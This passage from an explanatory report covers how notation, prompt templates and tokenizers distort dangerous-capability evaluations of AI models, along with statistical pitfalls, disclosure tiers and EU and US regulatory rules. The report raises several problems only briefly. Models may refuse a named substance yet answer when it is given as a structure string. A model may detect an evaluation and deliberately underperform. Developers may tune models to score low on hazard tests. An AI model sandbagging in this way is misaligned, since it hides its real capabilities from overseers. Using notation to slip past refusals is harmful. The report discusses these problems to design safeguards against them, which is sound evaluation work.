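| Model A | 80% of 160 | 40% of 40 | 72% | 60% |
| Model B | 85% of 80 | 45% of 120 | 61% | 65% |

Model B leads by 5 points in each group, but Model A leads by 11 points overall because 80% of its items were plain text, compared with 40% of B's, and both models score much higher on plain text. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It can arise when one developer leaves out items that another includes. For example, Google DeepMind left out the LAB-Bench questions about figures, which Anthropic included.

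The 11-point lead has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 9 points, so a significance test on the overall scores would not catch the problem. Adding more items in the same proportions would narrow the interval and make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

Reweighting removes the effect of the mix by averaging each model's group scores with the same weights. With equal weights, A scores 60% and B 65%. With A's mix of items, the scores would be 72% and 77%, and with B's mix they would be 56% and 61%. B is 5 points ahead each time because it leads by 5 points in both groups. The scores still depend on the weights, so the choice of weights can determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold. If the threshold were 65%, Model A would be above it with its own mix and below it with B's.

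B's 5-point lead is also weak evidence. The equally weighted scores have standard errors of 4.2 points for A and 3.0 for B, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about a 5-point lead for A to a 15-point lead for B. The data therefore don't show that B is better, but they do show that A's overall lead is not evidence that A is better.

If the two developers used different items, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 600 items of each kind per model. The number would be lower if both models answered the same items. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a typical comparison needed less than half as many items when the calculation accounted for the shared items. Using the same items also makes reweighting unnecessary, so reweighting is mainly useful for results that developers have already published separately.

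Other fields of AI testing have the same problem. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares algorithms for predicting when an event such as a death will occur, warns that overall rankings often mix an algorithm's ability with the difficulty of the datasets it was tested on. It gives each dataset a random intercept to correct for this. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) uses simulations to study how simple averages fail when items differ in difficulty and many results are missing. Methods that estimate each item's difficulty did better, though the simulated data followed the assumptions of those methods. These methods also need models to share some items, because if Models A and B had none in common, regression could not show whether A's plain-text items were easier than B's.

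### Small groups, chosen weights and saturated tests

Splitting a test into groups makes each score less certain. Model A's 40% on structure strings is based on 40 items and has an interval of plus or minus 15 points. Dividing those items by answer format might leave groups of 10, with intervals of about plus or minus 30 points. An evaluator can merge similar groups before looking at the results, for example by treating all forms of SMILES as one notation. Alternatively, a mixed model can pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. This usually reduces the error, but it would hide part of the effect if a small group really were unusual.

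More groups also mean more chances of a false flag. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Dhar and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with twice that, and so on. It then flags every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

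With a p-value of 0.023, Model 1 would just keep its flag if the evaluator tested only Models 1 and 2, because the limit for the smallest p-value would be 0.025. If the evaluator had also tested a third model and found nothing, the limit would be 0.017 and Model 1 would lose its flag. A reader therefore needs to know how many comparisons the evaluator made, including those that found nothing.

An evaluator who chooses the groups or weights after seeing the results can often get the ranking they want. Suppose model A led model B by 5 points on plain text and trailed by 10 on structure strings. A would be ahead overall if structure strings had less than a third of the weight, and B would be if they had more. A developer that prefers a low score on a hazard test could give more weight to the notation its model reads worst.

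The best protection is to fix the groups, weights and tests in advance and label anything else exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) took a similar approach, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a set of main tests, including one for an interaction between two test conditions, and reporting the secondary analyses separately as exploratory. Publishing the score and number of items for every group would let readers try their own weights.

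Even with fixed weights, very small leads may depend on which items happen to be in a test. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks using only the half of the items with the least differential item functioning (DIF) between families such as Llama and Qwen, reweighted to preserve each benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31 to 47% of the cross-family pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11 to 25% when the items were a random half with the same mix. On the fifth, both methods reversed about a third of the pairs. Zheng and Yang claim only that a lead of less than a point needs more support than the score itself, not that the items they kept make a better test.

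Scores split by format don't measure the effect of notation. Model A scored 40 points lower on structure strings than on plain text, but the structure-string items may have been harder chemistry. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. A test that uses SMILES only for chemistry would therefore produce a gap even if every model read SMILES perfectly. A large gap is still a good reason to test the same questions in two notations, and the evaluator can use it to choose which items to rewrite first.

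Notation effects are hard to find on saturated tests, where models get nearly everything right. Stewart and colleagues had to leave three of four safety datasets out of their analysis because models passed 92 to 94% of the items on average. If a model gets 97 of 100 questions right with names and 95 with SMILES, at most eight results can have changed, and no possible split between gains and losses would produce a flag. Tests that are far too hard for every model have the same problem.

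Near the top of the scale, whether there is an interaction can also depend on the choice of unit. Suppose using SMILES instead of names reduces every model's odds of a right answer by a third. A model that scores 50% with names would fall to 40%, while one that scores 95% would fall only to about 93%. The weaker model loses about four times as many percentage points, but the model-by-format term in a logistic regression would be zero. Both descriptions are correct, so the evaluator should say which one they use. The loss in points matters more when a danger threshold is set as a percentage.

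## What should be public, what regulators can obtain and what should stay confidential

Readers need scores for each item, or at least each group of items, to check a result for notation effects. But developers have good reasons not to publish everything about a dangerous-capability evaluation. An item may contain hazardous content, such as a step in making a weapon. A published test may enter the training data of later models, which could then answer from memory. A developer may also regard its tokenizer or hidden system message as a trade secret.

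Few input details carry all three risks, which are misuse, loss of trade secrets and contamination of later models. The name of a notation such as SMILES is public and harmless. A chat template may be a trade secret, but it contains no hazardous biological information. A complete item from a private test can be hazardous and can also contaminate later models. A developer that withholds its whole method because the test items are dangerous therefore also withholds many details it could safely publish.

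### Three schemes for layered disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by type. The Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers, and its scheme has three tiers:

- The public gets the research question, the general method, the main results and one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed.
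- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, also get detailed methods and "model enhancements", which is the Forum's term for elicitation techniques.
- Private datasets and specific weaknesses of a model go only to those who need them, such as the developer and sometimes the government.

The Forum says evaluators should report their methods in full for public benchmarks, so a developer following this advice would publish its prompt template for LAB-Bench or WMDP. For private tests, the template probably belongs in the second tier. The Forum's experts disagreed about whether elicitation methods should be public, though many thought they should. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing general principles or the number of hours spent, but readers couldn't learn from either what the prompt looked like.

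ISED sorts information by audience: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the model's developer, who may need to know about a weakness to fix it. When a dataset is too dangerous to release, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they built and checked it, and provide metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. Format tags would fit this advice. A harmless question about toluene, in the same template and notation as the hidden items, could be the synthetic example.

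The two schemes differ most in their defaults. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe, while ISED would publish as much as possible and withhold specific details for specific reasons. Suppose nobody has assessed whether the share of items that use SMILES is sensitive. The Forum's default would keep that number restricted, and ISED's would release it. ISED's default seems better for numbers like this, which are useful to readers and hard to misuse.

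Under McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive information without losing credit if it gives the information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and says so in the model report. The independent party then provides an attestation, a statement about what it saw. For example, an institute might write: "We read all 200 items. Sixty contain a SMILES string, and rewriting those as names changed the model's score by 3 points."

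Readers would learn far more about notation from that than from one redacted example. But to confirm what the harness sent to the model, an institute would need the logs as well as the items. It would also need enough time to run the second version.

Applied to the details of the input, the three schemes suggest roughly this division:

| Detail | Main risk of publishing it | Widest suitable audience |
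|---|---|---|
| Notations used, and number of items in each | Very small if the groups are large | Public |
| Token limits, and which tokens count | Very small | Public |
| Ordinary prompt template | A model may learn to recognise the test | Public, at least after the run |
| Prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | Other people can use it | Developer and regulators |
| Chat template and hidden system message | Trade secret | Regulators, unless the developer publishes them |
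| Tags and results for each private item | Hints about the item | Trusted evaluators and regulators |
| Refusal rates by notation | May show how to avoid refusals | Developer and regulators until fixed |
| Hazardous items and their answers | Hazardous content and contamination | The few people who need them |

A notation-sensitivity flag could show people how to get around a model's safeguards if the model refuses questions that name a substance but answers when given a structure string instead. The Frontier Model Forum would keep such a weakness private until the developer fixes it, or for a set period such as 12 months. Evaluators should therefore separate refusals from wrong answers before publishing a flag.

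### What a tag reveals about a hidden item

The risk comes from combining several details about a biology question. The tag "protein sequence" alone reveals almost nothing, because there are millions of proteins and readers would expect some of them in a biology test.

Suppose an evaluator hides the molecule in the question "How many carbon atoms does this molecule have?" but publishes the rest of the item's record. The tag gives the notation as SMILES and the item's length as 56 characters. The visible text and the space after it take up 47, so the hidden string has nine. That excludes benzene, whose usual SMILES string has eight characters, but leaves toluene, phenol and aniline, among others. If the record also gives the answer, 7, only toluene fits among those three.

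Publishing the exact length of a protein sequence can help readers identify the protein. "Protein sequence, 110 letters" fits the human insulin sequence and many others, but it would make a reader who already suspected insulin more confident. Publishing lengths in broad bands, such as 100 to 500 characters, would remove most of this information. The evaluator can keep the exact length, the token count and the answer in its records.

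Totals for groups of items avoid most of these hints, but they can still reveal individual results. If only one item contains a protein sequence, the score for protein items is the model's result on that item. Readers can also work out a result by subtracting one total from another. If a developer reports that a model got 12 of 20 protein items right, then adds an item and reports 13 of 21, the model must have got the new item right, assuming its other answers stayed the same.

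An evaluator can reduce this risk by setting a minimum group size, such as ten items, and merging smaller groups. In a private test with 33 questions, a minimum of ten would allow at most three groups, which is still enough to separate ordinary prose from structure strings if each group has at least ten items. The evaluator should also publish new totals only after changing several items at once.

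Group totals contain no question text, so a model can't memorise answers from them. Example questions are a bigger contamination risk. ISED warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar training data, and concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially. An evaluator who publishes examples should write them specifically for publication or leave them out of the score.

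### How much of a tokenizer to disclose

A developer can disclose a tokenizer at three levels:

| What the developer discloses | What a reader can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Whether two runs used the same tokenizer | How it splits any text |
| Token count for each item | How long the input was and how much of a budget it used | Where the token boundaries are |
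| Full vocabulary and splitting rules | The exact tokens for any known text | Any text that the host adds |

The complete tokenizers for Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o are public, as is Mistral AI's Tekken tokenizer. OpenAI, Google (for Gemini) and Anthropic (for Claude) also offer token-counting services, though Anthropic's returns only the total number of tokens.

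A token-counting service is little help with private tests, because a reader needs the text to count its tokens. The developer would have to publish the counts itself. An average for each group of items would usually show whether one model received much longer inputs than another, and it would reveal less than exact counts for every item.

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping a tokenizer's vocabulary secret. Byte-pair merges depend on which character pairs were common in the text used to build the vocabulary, so a competitor might learn something about that text. This doesn't justify withholding the version identifier, because a developer could publish a hash of the tokenizer's files, which would change with the tokenizer but reveal none of its entries.

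### What regulators can require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm. Annex XI requires providers to document the format of a model's inputs and outputs. This requirement covers what the model accepts in general, such as text or images, but not how an evaluator wrote each test item.

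The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is more specific about evaluations. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, but following it does not prove that they do. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

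Before releasing a model, signatories promise to send a model report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers. The evaluations behind it have to meet Appendix 3 of the Code. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts the text, gives the appendix's three requirements as internal validity (freedom from errors in method), external validity (relevance outside the test) and reproducibility. Several passages could cover input formats:

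| Where in the Code | Operative words | Does it cover input formats? |
|---|---|---|
| Model report, methods | "how the evaluations were conducted" | Only in general terms |
| Model report, samples | "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" | Yes, for the sampled items |
| Definition of internal validity | "disclosure of environmental parameters used" | Possibly, but only as an example of good practice |
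| Definition of reproducibility | "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions" | Yes in substance, because different inputs could change the result |

None of these passages mentions notation, the prompt template or the tokenizer, so a developer could describe its tests in general terms, supply the five samples, and leave the AI Office to work out those details.

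Five random samples are better than the single chosen example that STREAM requires, but they can easily omit a notation. If a tenth of the items use SMILES, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will. The AI Office would need about 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one SMILES item. It can ask for more samples under the Code, which requires signatories to supply "a sufficiently large number" on request.

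The Code's elicitation rule could have a larger effect. It requires signatories to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". Those actors can use free notation converters, so a developer that tested its model only in SELFIES, without such tools, would arguably fall short of the rule even if it described the test accurately.

Input formats could also affect which models face lighter requirements. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on short tests of general and hazardous capabilities. The signatory then doesn't need outside evaluators for that model under Appendix 3 or have to publish a summary of the model report. A more capable new model could meet this condition by scoring 48% against the older model's 50% only because it handles the old prompt template badly.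 The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but a developer can't choose a sensible margin for format effects without measuring them.

Under the Code, most of this information goes to regulators. The AI Office gets the model report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only if publishing it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Developers can run lighter tests during development that don't have to meet Appendix 3.

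### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request a provider's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This could include item tags, a chat template or a tokenizer, but the Commission has to state what information it wants and why it needs it.

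The European Commission can also test a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lists APIs, source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure among the kinds of access the Commission may demand. With enough of that access, its experts could read the tokenizer and chat template directly. They could also run the same test items in two notations, and would learn more from that than from a developer's written description.

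The regulation lets the Commission set minimum technical requirements, including performance, for the access it receives, which might prevent some cases of degraded serving. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer doesn't get a copy of a private test. The outside experts the Commission appoints must keep business secrets confidential. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

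The first information requests went out in late August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about copyright and training data and the other about safety, including independent evaluations. It attributes the figure of more than 30 to the copyright set, whereas Borak doesn't separate the two.

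Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. In October, Arab 48 wrote that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not establish a breach. The Commission has not published its questions, so outsiders can't tell whether any concern input formats.

American state laws require less detail about tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and to state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted version for five years. The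 act doesn't specify how developers should describe test inputs.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to replicate them. That requirement would have covered notation and prompts much more clearly than the European rules do. Lawmakers later rewrote the act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's more closely, and California's has no replication requirement.

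### Is the extra detail worth the work?

Safety teams already work to tight deadlines, and a model's reasoning effort or access to tools may change its score more than the input format does. If a team doesn't have time to describe everything, it should probably describe those two settings first.

But most input details take little time to report, and the evaluator already has the prompt template and the token limit. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria. Tagging every item takes longer, but it only has to be done once.

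A format change as small as replacing one separator in a prompt moved some models' MMLU scores by more than 18 points. Notation may affect a hazard test less, but readers can't estimate the effect unless they know how many items contain structure strings.

Another objection is that developers will fill in fields without telling readers anything useful. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming or limit innovation. To try to prevent superficial answers, McCaslin and colleagues asked specific questions, preferring to ask about the question-writers' experience than about how the developer built the test. A form for input formats could likewise ask "How many items contain a molecule, and in which notation?" instead of "Describe the input format." It should also have room for comments, because some tests won't fit the fields.

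A developer that knows a test's format can also train its model for that format. This would make comparisons of ordinary benchmark scores unreliable, but on a hazard test the more worrying forms of gaming lower the score. A developer could choose a notation the model reads badly, or train it to do badly whenever it sees the test's template. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars as a warning about misleading safety claims. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming.

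Publishing the notation makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. To guard against models that recognise a template, an evaluator can use an unpublished one for part of the test and release it afterwards. If the score is much higher with the unpublished template, the published result is suspect. An evaluator can also check for tuning to a notation by rewriting a random sample of items in an unannounced one.

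### A short minimum, with more detail near a threshold

The Code accepts that the amount of detail in a report should be proportionate to the risk, and ISED takes a similar view. A sensible minimum for every published result would be:

- the number of items in each notation and medium, with very small groups merged
- the prompt template, or a harmless example in the same form if the template is sensitive
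- the answer format and scoring rule
- the exact model version and a tokenizer identifier
- the token limit, and which tokens count towards it

A developer should provide more than the minimum when the input format could change the conclusion. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% and a model gets 40% of 200 items right. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 47%. If a pilot test suggests that another notation could add 5 points, the model could plausibly score about 52%, which is above the threshold. The developer should then run the affected items in a second notation, publish the scores by group, and give the item-level records to a regulator or an independent evaluator. If the model had scored 30%, the same calculation would give about 41%, and the minimum would normally be enough.

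The Frontier Model Forum reports a related argument from some experts, who want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private if the model has crossed the threshold. This makes sense for input formats too, because a better notation might change the conclusion about a model that scored below the threshold, but not about one that already scored above it.

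A developer could exploit this approach by using an awkward notation to get a score so low that it never has to provide the extra detail. The pilot test therefore has to come first and include at least one notation that similar models read well. Even 30 paired items would probably reveal a 40-point loss, but they could easily miss a 5-point loss.
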